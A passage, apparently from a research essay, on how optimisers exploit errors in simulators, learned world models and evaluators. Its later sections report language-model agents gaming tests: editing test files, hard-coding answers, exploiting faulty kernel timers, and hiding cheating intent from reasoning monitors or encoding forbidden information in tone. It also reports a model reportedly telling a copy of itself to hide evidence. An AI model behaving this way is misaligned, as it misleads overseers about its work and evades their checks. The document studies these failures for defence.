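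This is often the best result one could hope for, but it undermines the argument for why randomised solutions transfer. Jakobi wanted controllers to ignore the details that vary, and he says the aim is not for them to learn how to deal with each case in turn. A controller that identifies the current setting depends on those details and on its ability to recognise them. On a real floor unlike any in training, such as one with a few patches of oil, it may detect good grip, classify the floor as dry, and enter the bend at full speed. It could also learn a separate exploit for each kind of simulated floor and use whichever one fits. An average score over all the trials doesn't show whether a controller ignores a detail or has learned to recognise it.

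### Do varied goals produce modular solutions?

Engineers can vary the task as well as the conditions, in the hope of getting modular solutions, whose parts do separate jobs and can be replaced separately. Modules would restore some of what engineers lose when a search ignores the usual description of a circuit.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved simulated circuits of NAND gates with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was

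(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The other goal had OR in place of AND. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits usually worked but had no clear modules. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the search tended to find circuits with one module for each XOR and a third that combined their outputs. After a switch, these circuits adapted to the new goal within a few generations.

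The two goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal is right only half the time on the other. A small change to the last part of a modular circuit corrects all eight answers at once, whereas a change that corrects some answers in a tangled circuit is likely to spoil others. Frequent switching between the goals therefore favours modular circuits, because they are easier to change.

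This depends on the goals sharing parts. Kashtan and Alon built both goals from the same two XORs, and if the new goal had nothing in common with the old one, keeping the old modules would bring no benefit. An engineer using this method therefore has to know roughly which modules they want. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) that modular networks also evolve under a single constant goal if the score includes a penalty for connections, which is much easier to arrange than varied goals.

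Neither experiment gives direct evidence about omitted mechanisms, because the simulated parts affected each other only through their declared connections. On a real chip, a search could still find designs that rely on modules disturbing each other through the power wiring. Jakobi's method could be applied here by putting each module in a different place on the chip in every trial, so that its neighbours keep changing. A module that needs a particular neighbour would then score lower, as the timer does in a cold room.

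## Learned simulators: where to trust them and how to correct them

Jakobi's method assumes that somebody wrote the simulator and can list what to vary. A learned model, such as a neural network fitted to recordings of a real system, has no such list. It is usually accurate in situations close to those recorded and can be wrong by any amount elsewhere.

Suppose a robot's real walking speed in metres per second is v = f − 0.25f², where f is the number of strides per second. The speed peaks at 1 when f = 2 and falls to zero at f = 4, where the feet only slip. An engineer has recorded runs only for f between 0.5 and 1, and fits a straight line to them:

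v = 0.125 + 0.625f

Within the recorded range, the line is off by at most 0.016 metres per second. But a search that can set f as high as 4 will choose 4, where the line predicts 2.6 metres per second and the real robot stays in place.

If the line had been too low outside the recorded range, the search would have stayed near the recordings and missed the best gait, which is a much milder failure. The search is drawn only towards overestimates. This is the optimiser's curse, with the added difficulty that the errors grow with distance from the data and the search controls that distance.

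### The Doom experiment

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a level from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The experiment had five steps:

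1. A program played 10,000 games with random moves and recorded them.
2. A neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, the learned model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. Evolution tuned a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers to survive as long as possible in the learned model.
5. The controller played 100 games of real Doom.

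In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some of the model's games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. No movement does this in the real game, so the agent was clearly exploiting an error in the model.

Part of the reason is that the agent reached situations unlike those in the recordings, and the model was wrong about them. The controller also received the model's internal memory as input. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the paper, compares this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of just the screen. A search can then find movements that push this memory towards states without fireballs.

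Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by adding randomness. Their model gives probabilities for several possible next frames and draws one. A temperature setting, τ, changes how often it draws the unlikely ones. In the usual formula, an outcome with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). If the model gives a monster a 5% chance of firing at some moment, the monster fires 5% of the time at τ = 1, about 7% at τ = 1.15, 0.3% at τ = 0.5, and about once in 6 trillion draws at τ = 0.1.

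| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so training at the two lowest temperatures was useless.

The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the top row. In that row, at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent didn't need to exploit anything to survive and had no fireballs to practise dodging.

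At higher temperatures the monsters do fire, and a trick that depends on an exact sequence of predicted frames often fails because the model draws a different frame. Randomisation gives the same protection in a hand-written simulator. With too much randomness, though, the fireballs move so erratically that the agent sometimes dies whatever it does. Skill then affects the score less, which makes it harder for the search to select better agents. The agent trained at temperature 1.30 also played more cautiously. Its real scores had a standard deviation of 139, compared with 556 for the agent trained at 1.15.

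An engineer who saw only the scores in the model would have chosen 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber knew that 1.15 was better because they had tested the agents in the real game.

### Lowering the score where the model is uncertain

A high temperature adds randomness everywhere, including where the model is accurate. Pessimism instead lowers the score only where the prediction is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an agent from recorded data with the reward

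r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward for action a in situation s, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts.

One way to estimate u is to train an ensemble, a group of models fit to the same data from different random starting values, and measure how much their predictions disagree. The models mostly agree near the data because they have to fit the same examples, but they may disagree more further away, where there are no examples to constrain them.

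Suppose a robot earns one point for each metre it moves forward in the next second. Four models predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres for a steady step. For a leap that the robot has never tried, they predict 0.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.4. The averages are 1.0 and 1.5, so without a penalty the robot leaps. Let u be the largest gap between any two predictions, which is 0.2 for the step and 2.2 for the leap, and subtract λu from each average. With λ = 0.5, the step scores 0.9 and the leap 0.4, so the robot steps. With λ = 0.1, they score 0.98 and 1.28, so it leaps. The step scores higher whenever λ is above 0.25.

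Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, π. Let J(π) be the total reward it really earns, M(π) the total that the model predicts, and U(π) the total uncertainty it meets in the model. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, then M(π) differs from J(π) by at most λU(π). Training returns the policy π* with the highest value of M − λU, so for any other policy π

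J(π*) ≥ M(π*) − λU(π*) ≥ M(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

The trained policy therefore does at least nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, which should include the policy that collected the data.

Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. Suppose each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, a common choice. With no further assumptions about the task, λ is then 99 times the largest possible reward for one step under the theory. A 1% chance of a wrong prediction would therefore bring a penalty at least about as large as that reward, and the agent would hardly try anything new. Yu and colleagues instead choose λ by hand. They set u to the largest amount of noise that any network in their ensemble predicts, a choice they say has no theoretical guarantee.

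The noise that networks predict differs from the disagreement among them. Networks trained on thousands of dice throws will agree that the results vary widely. In an unfamiliar situation, each network may predict a different precise result. A penalty on predicted noise would discourage throwing dice, which the models describe correctly, and could miss the unfamiliar situation. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the MOPO experiments tried only predicted noise, and that later researchers tried measures based on the ensemble.

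Even this imperfect penalty usually helped when Yu and colleagues tested it on 12 sets of recordings from simulated running, hopping and walking robots. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the penalty raised the average score on 11 of the 12 sets, though some averages varied widely between runs. The exception was a one-legged hopper with partly expert data, which scored 23.7 with the penalty, 56.0 without it and 111.9 when it simply imitated the data.

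A pessimistic agent can still learn to do better than the behavior in the recordings. In another test, the recordings came from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, but the new reward was for running at a 30-degree angle. The agent trained with the penalty scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 14 for the agent trained without the penalty.

### Stopping at the edge of the data

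A penalty in points has a weakness, which is that a large enough false reward can outweigh it. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, prevent this by ending the simulated trial when the models disagree too much. They train four networks, f₁ to f₄, to predict the next state, and calculate

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

which is the largest distance between any two predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, the trial moves to a state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which carries a heavy penalty. The agent then can't collect any reward that the model predicts beyond that point, however large. The disadvantage, as Yu and colleagues note, is that the agent also can't take a few risky steps through uncertain territory and return.

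Kidambi and colleagues compared this with unguarded training in the same kind of learned model. Without the guard, real performance was good at first but fell quickly after a few hundred updates for three of the four simulated robots. With the guard, performance rose steadily. The agent's score in the pessimistic model never went far above its real score, so an engineer could use the model score as a cautious forecast.

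On the 12 sets of recordings that Yu and colleagues used, MOReL averaged 64 points and MOPO 37. MOReL scored higher on all eight sets from the hopper and the walker, and MOPO on all four from the running robot. One bad step can make a hopper fall, which may be why MOReL's strict refusal helped. The comparison is rough because each team ran its own method and the number of runs differed.

The reward in the HALT state should be worse than anything the agent could expect by carrying on. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends trials at the edge of the trusted region, but with a reward of zero from then on. That deters an agent that would otherwise earn points. But if a robot loses a point for every second until it reaches its goal, ending the trial early raises its score, so training would send it into the unknown region.

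### Keeping predictions short

Errors also build up when a model's predictions become its next inputs. If each prediction has a 99% chance of staying close enough to reality, the chance that all of them do is 86% over 15 steps, 13% over 200, and 0.7% over 500.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (*When to Trust Your Model*, 2019) use a learned model to predict a few steps ahead from a state the agent has visited, then start again from another visited state. Many short sequences can supply as much training data as a few long ones. On the hopper task, the best schedule lengthened the sequences from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step sequences kept much of the benefit, 200-step sequences did worse, and 500-step sequences were too inaccurate to be useful.

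Their theory at first gave its strongest guarantee for zero predicted steps, which meant not using the model at all, because it assumed that the model's error would rise steeply as the policy changed. They then measured the rise and found that it was slower when the model had more training data. If the error rate is low enough, the theory supports short predicted sequences.

In these experiments, the learned models tended to predict lower scores than the agents really earned, whereas exploitation produces predictions that are too high. Short sequences were probably not the only reason, because the method also used an ensemble and kept retraining it on new real data. They also don't remove an error that the agent can exploit in one step. If the model wrongly predicts that a single kick moves the robot ten metres, the agent can still learn to kick.

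A fixed length is also crude, since a model may be reliable for 50 steps on a flat floor but only two on a staircase. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on this method by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the predicted sequences to that estimate.

### Designing molecules and materials

A model that predicts how well a protein will glow makes one prediction per design, so there is no sequence of predictions to shorten. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) instead change how the model learns in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They wanted to find better proteins, DNA sequences, superconductors and robot bodies using only records of past experiments.

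During training, their method repeatedly runs a trial search. It takes recorded designs and changes each one over 50 steps in whatever direction raises the model's prediction. These are the designs a real search would be likely to reach, so training lowers the predictions for them. To keep the model from becoming too gloomy about everything, training also raises the predictions for recorded designs. The quantity it minimises is

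½ × (average squared error on the records) + α × (average prediction for the designs found − average prediction for the recorded designs)

If α is too small, the overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the recorded designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly where training has lowered the predictions. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the model doesn't overestimate these designs on average, but the proof doesn't cover a much longer search.

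The method was best or about equal to the best on four of seven tasks, and it had the highest average score. Unguarded search did badly on a four-legged robot whose body has 60 adjustable numbers, scoring 0.293 when the best recorded body scored 0.565. On eight-letter DNA sequences, unguarded search scored 0.977 and the conservative model 0.945. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, so a search can't get very far from the data.

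These results are further from practice than the list of tasks suggests. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one, so a method could do well even if the other 127 were poor. No laboratory made the designs. For the superconductors, the proteins and the longer DNA sequences, the "true" score came from another learned model.

### When the models are wrong together

Trabucco and colleagues also tested an ensemble that gave each design the lowest of its members' predictions. On the robot bodies it scored 0.479, better than a single model but still below the best recorded body. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that all the members overrated the same bad bodies.

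The error of model i can be written as b + eᵢ, where b is the same for every model and eᵢ differs. Disagreement between the models reflects only eᵢ. In the walking example, suppose the engineer fits several straight lines to slightly different samples of the recorded runs and gets slopes between 0.60 and 0.65. At four strides per second, the lines predict between 2.54 and 2.71 metres per second. They differ by only 0.16, yet each is wrong by more than 2.5. λ would have to be above 12.5 to make the search prefer one stride per second.

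Models share errors when they all have the same gap in their data, use the same kind of function, or lack the same variable. Networks trained on a robot walking across a table may all predict that it can keep walking past the edge. Starting them from different random numbers or adding more networks of the same kind doesn't help. Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat. For example, a parabola fitted to the walking data would disagree strongly with the lines at four strides.

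A disagreement penalty can even concentrate a search on errors the models share. It lowers the scores of designs for which the models' predictions differ, so the search favors designs for which the predictions agree, even if they are wrong.

### Testing the winners and refitting

Real tests can reveal a shared error. If the engineer runs the robot at four strides per second, it goes nowhere. A parabola fitted to the recorded runs and this failure peaks at two strides per second, the true optimum. This example is unusually favorable because the real curve is a parabola. But testing the search's top candidate is generally informative, since a search tends to return candidates that the model overrates.

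Ha and Schmidhuber describe this as a loop for tasks harder than their Doom level: run the agent in the real environment, record what happens, retrain the model on it, train the agent in the model again, and repeat until the agent succeeds. The Doom agent needed only one pass. In a second pass, the model would have learned from games in which fireballs didn't vanish.

They also suggest rewarding the agent, while it collects data, for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. Pessimism penalises the agent for much the same thing. An engineer can use both by rewarding uncertainty when gathering data under supervision and penalising it when training the policy that people will use.

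The number of rounds needed depends on how well each correction generalises. Suppose a model overrates designs in 200 separate regions. The engineer may need 200 tests if each one corrects only the region it lands in, but if each round of refitting removes 90% of the remaining regions, three rounds leave fewer than one on average. The engineer can't know beforehand how well the corrections will generalise, but can track the gap between the winner's predicted and measured scores, which should shrink from round to round.

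Testing only the designs that the model scores highest misses good designs that it scores too low. It helps to also test some candidates chosen at random or because they differ from everything tested so far. Refitting the model also requires new tests, and with aircraft or medical treatments these are often too expensive or dangerous. This is why so much of this research uses only recorded data.

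### Learning where a simulator can be trusted

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, keep a hand-written simulator and use real tests to learn where its predictions match reality. They call this the transferability approach. They considered Jakobi's randomisation, but objected that it offers no general method for choosing what to vary, and that this choice is especially hard for legged robots.

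The robot had four legs and eight motors, and two numbers determined its gait. Each gait's score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. The winning gaits from ten searches in simulation averaged 1,294 millimetres in the simulator and 411 on the real robot. Most of the difference came from slipping feet and unstable gaits, which the simulator modelled badly.

The gait had only two parameters, so 5,500 tests on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation could map almost everything the robot might do. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. Still, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres on both maps, so the simulator was accurate for some good gaits, and the search had to be kept among them.

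Running 5,500 real tests for every robot is impractical, so the method uses about ten. Every 20 generations, it runs the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the robot and compares the real path with the simulated one. From these tests it predicts how well the simulator will match reality for any other gait, giving the most weight to similar gaits it has tested. It judges similarity by the distance covered in simulation, the average height of the body and the final heading. The search then favours gaits that go far in simulation and are predicted to match reality well. At the end, the engineer takes the fastest gait whose predicted match is above a chosen level.

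Ten tests may be enough to learn when a legged robot's simulator fails, though they would be far too few to learn how the robot moves. For example, a simulated robot may bounce much too high when its feet hit the ground. A simple limit on body height would catch all such gaits without knowledge of how a real robot bounces.

The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality. They went further on the real robot than gaits from the other methods tested, including a search run directly on the robot with 20 tests, but fell short of the best possible gait, which covered about 1.5 metres. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports one solution from this approach that walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. It also mentions later uses of the approach for a humanoid robot and a damaged six-legged one.

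Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is easy, with only two adjustable numbers and many good gaits. The model that predicts how well the simulation matches reality is also learned, from only ten tests, so a search could find gaits for which its predictions are wrong. Testing gaits from the current population reduces this risk because the new tests cover the kinds of gaits the search is now producing.

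### Recent learned world models

Learned models have become much larger and more accurate since the Doom experiment, but researchers still build in the same protections. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for real robots inside a model learned from recorded data. It adapts the MOPO penalty to discourage the policy from exploiting unreliable predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also teaches uncertainty penalties and warns about models that "hallucinate profitable transitions in unknown regions". These protections are only indirect evidence that exploitation remains a problem, since engineers might keep an easy precaution even if they rarely needed it.

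In 2025, however, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that an agent called Dreamer 4 had obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It had learned from recordings and from practice inside a learned model, without playing the game itself during training. Any errors in that model didn't stop the agent from succeeding in the real game. To find out how much the agent relied on the model's errors, researchers would need to compare its scores in the model and in the real game as training continues, as Kidambi and colleagues did for their simulated robots.

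## Language-model agents and the software they are trained in

Thompson's search had no access to the rules that digital designers follow, and the Doom agent had no information showing that real fireballs don't vanish. Language models, by contrast, have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many discussions of good and bad programming, and they receive their tasks in words. A developer can write in the instructions that a program should work for every input, not just for the tests. Exploitation still continues, so developers need to know whether the agents misunderstand the instructions or understand them and act against them.

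A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools for tasks such as editing files and running programs. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning on bugs that people have already fixed. In the usual setup, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the agent gets a bug report and a copy of the software project from before the fix. When the agent finishes, the training software runs hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass on the one people fixed. The agent earns its reward if its own version passes.

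This arrangement depends on abstractions that seem too obvious to write down:

| Abstraction | What it omits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests means the program works | inputs that no test covers | the program contains the expected answers and little else |
| The timer measures speed | work done where the timer doesn't look | the program does part of its work outside the timed period |
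| The test machine is isolated and holds only the problem | leftover files | the agent finds the official fix on the machine |

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports the last of these failures in both training and later evaluations. Agents looked up fixes in a project's saved history or copied the missing code from another version of the program on the same machine.

A program that contains only the expected answers is a case of error exploitation, because it fails when used for anything else. Copying the official fix is closer to omitted-mechanism use, because it does remove the bug, just as the improvised timer did light its lamp. But copying doesn't work on bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which are the ones people want an agent to fix.

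### Generated code and a faulty stopwatch

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented a system in which language models wrote and evolved kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning. Outside analysts couldn't confirm the gains. Sakana then admitted that its system had learned to exploit a memory fault in the evaluation program, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results.

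*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar fault in KernelBench, a widely used set of GPU-programming tasks. The test program ran a correct reference solution first, and the tested kernel then received the same memory for its output. The correct answers were still there, so a kernel that computed only part of the output passed. Running the tested kernel first fixed the problem.

Sakana's researchers examined the problem in a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they removed the more than 80 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times.

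Two of Lange and colleagues' examples have little to do with a broken measuring program. One kernel ran 123 times as fast as the reference by always returning 1. Its task ended with a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, and the list had only one entry, so 1 was always the right answer. Another ran 51 times as fast because it only scaled each row, while the reference did a full matrix multiplication to get the same result. Lange and colleagues call both of these exploits, which seems harsh, since a good programmer would have made the second change too. But a speedup over a needlessly slow reference is weak evidence of how much time the kernel would save in real software.

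The new benchmark runs each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and times it in more than one way. The best speedups on it were about 2.5 times, a more believable figure than 100.

Agents have since found other ways around the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) groups these methods into three types: doing work where the timer doesn't register it, reusing results stored during an earlier repetition, and altering the measuring environment. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the Sakana failure as a missing validity condition. Users assumed that a kernel worked for a whole class of input sizes, but the tests had covered only some. *Kernel Contracts* proposes writing this assumption down and testing it on sizes that the search has never used, but acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate exploitation.

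### One agent, three measurements

Exploitation can also make it hard to measure how capable an agent is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

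| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range of the tasks |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating attempts as failures is too strict if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the estimates robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

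OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

### When a language model is the judge

Language models now often score the work of other programs, and a search can then exploit the scoring model's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system meant to fill an archive with programming puzzles for every combination of skills. One model wrote the puzzles, and another sorted them by the skills they required. In one experiment, the first model wrote simple, irrelevant programs and labelled them, in comments at the top, as needing advanced techniques. The second model copied these labels, and the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

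Mikayel Samvelyan's team ran into a similar problem while searching for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers. The search found prompts so strange that the judge scoring the answers classified safe ones as unsafe. The team replaced the scores with direct comparisons between answers, which proved harder to exploit.

Researchers trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, using a language model's judgments of what counts as progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and the scoring program recorded success in an unprecedented 40% of games. But the agent had mostly stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. While a character hallucinates, the monsters on the screen keep changing appearance. Sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program counted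 this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier, weaker agents had never found this trick.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that the common sense in large models doesn't prevent exploitation. The cases support that conclusion, but they give less evidence about whether the agents recognised what people wanted. The NetHack agent was an ordinary reinforcement learner that followed a reward derived from a language model, and nobody had told it in words that hallucinated Oracles don't count.

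### Do the agents know what people want?

Such failures may occur because an agent does not know what its designers intend, perhaps because the instructions are vague. Or the agent may have this information and act against it because training rewarded results. It is unclear what "know" means for a language model, so it helps to test whether the cheating stops when someone states the intention clearly.

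Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested this with coding tasks that no program can pass while following the written description. They had a language model change the tests of ordinary tasks to contradict the description. For instance, a test might require a function that counts certain numbers to return 3 when the description makes the answer 2. In another version, the tests contradicted each other. The researchers told the agents that the description had priority, so any agent that passed had violated its instructions. For the larger tasks, they removed any altered test that the original correct solution still passed.

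The agents could read and edit the test files and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. They passed by editing the tests, making comparisons always come out true, returning different results when called again with the same input, and recognising the test cases and returning the expected values. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks that were based on real software projects and had one altered test, but on only 2.9% of comparable short, single-file problems.

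The effect of the instructions varied between models. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions. When the researchers told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to tailor its code to the tests, the rate fell to 1%. This drop would be expected if GPT-5 had cheated only because the loose instructions left unclear which requirement mattered more. One of the loose prompts asked it both to follow the description and to pass every test, which was impossible. But OpenAI's o3 still cheated a third of the time under the same strict instructions.

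On the larger projects, strict instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The Claude models cheated mostly by editing tests, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden. A lack of information can't explain that, but an instruction may have less influence after many steps of a long task.

The most revealing change let the agents stop and ask for human help when they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. An agent has to detect an error to use this option sensibly, so in most of the cases where GPT-5 had cheated, it could probably detect the contradiction, but its only accepted response was to fail. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

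These experiments changed only the instructions. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers have to test the same model before and after it trains in a faulty environment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, training it in exploitable coding environments and testing it on impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench. Some copies of the model had first gone through character training, which teaches a model to act on stated rules or values, but this didn't prevent the exploitation. The tests also included tasks that the model had not trained on, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit one set of tests.

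*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also failed to correct exploitation in text versions of small grid puzzles, where the reward leaves out part of what the designers want. This is unsurprising, because more training on a faulty reward can't supply the missing part.

Both readings are right about some cases. Vague or contradictory instructions explain much of the cheating on short tasks, and developers can easily fix them. They don't explain why agents edit files after being told not to. They explain concealment even less, since an agent that thought its behaviour was acceptable would have no reason to hide it. A cleaner experiment would train four copies of one model, one for each combination of clear or unclear instructions and a reward or no reward for exploits. If the copy with clear instructions and a reward for exploits still learned to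 cheat, its cheating could not be explained by ignorance.

### Repairing the environment

The obvious response is to remove the fault. *Maco-RL* removed saved histories, leftover builds and duplicate code from its training machines. It also kept the test files separate and restored them before scoring, so an agent's edits to them had no effect on the result.

Such repairs work well against the faults they address. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, possible tasks, because programmers learn a lot from running tests. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. This restriction helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing the tests, but it did not stop agents from recognising a test and returning the expected answer.

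A fault can be repaired only after somebody has found it. If the agent has already learned to exploit such faults, repairing one environment doesn't change how the agent behaves in others. This is a good reason to repair an environment before training, since an agent that has never been rewarded for using leftover files is less likely to search for them on the next machine.

Clear instructions take even less effort, and they don't require a list of faults. The strict wording in ImpossibleBench did not mention rigged comparisons or answers that change between calls, but on short problems it nearly eliminated every kind of cheating by GPT-5. Instructions work only if the agent gives them more weight than the score, which it often did not do on the larger projects.

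### Penalties and what they teach

Developers can also look for exploits during training and withhold the reward or subtract points when they find one. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write GPU code. Whenever the reward jumped sharply, a second model checked whether the code exploited the scoring, using the three most similar past exploits as examples. The training also reduced sudden gains in reward so that no single high score could dominate the training.

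This assumes that the detector recognises exploits. The stored examples should help with variations on old exploits, but a new kind has no close match in the database. An exploit that raises the score only a little never triggers the check. In ImpossibleBench, language models that read transcripts detected 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but 42–65% on larger projects.

What a penalty teaches depends on these rates. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point if it goes undetected and loses 1 point if the detector finds it. With a detection rate of p, its average reward is

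(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Suppose an undetected exploit or an honest success earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and a detected exploit loses 1 point. A crude exploit that the detector finds 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, so training removes it. An elaborate one that it finds 40% of the time earns 0.2. If an honest attempt at the same hard task succeeds once in ten tries, it earns only 0.1, so training favours the elaborate exploit. Raising the penalty above 1.25 points would reverse this, but no penalty will remove an exploit that the detector never finds.

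In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when a second model found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down its intention. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training against a model's written reasoning. METR also warns that a future model might show fewer faults only because it has become better at evading detection.

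Another experiment provides weaker evidence of the same thing. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to decide on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the training data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so using nationality raised the score.

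The model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed too. However, the researchers also accidentally ran a version in which the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The case shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a hidden code, but not that the penalty caused it.

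### Approving steps instead of outcomes

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, was the method that these researchers were testing. It targets exploits that need several steps, in which an early action prepares a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

while MONA maximises

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action

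The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on. It must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which the researchers scored on the model's own tests. The first step earned a reward if the tests were correct, regardless of how thorough they were. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for correctness, and the program then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Over both steps, easy tests lead to 2 points and thorough ones to 1.6, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests. MONA counts only the first point when training the model to write tests, so the two choices tie and training doesn't favour easy tests.

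Across ten training runs of each method, ordinary training produced programs that scored high on the model's own tests but poorly on a separate, thorough set. With the same rewards available, MONA produced programs that did better on the thorough set, though they scored lower on the model's own tests. In the loan task, the MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. In a small grid puzzle, agents that planned far ahead blocked a camera so that they could score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

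Another loan experiment tested the condition on approval. The researchers passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the result as the approval, instead of asking a judge whether the application seemed good. The model soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its text, and the exploit returned.

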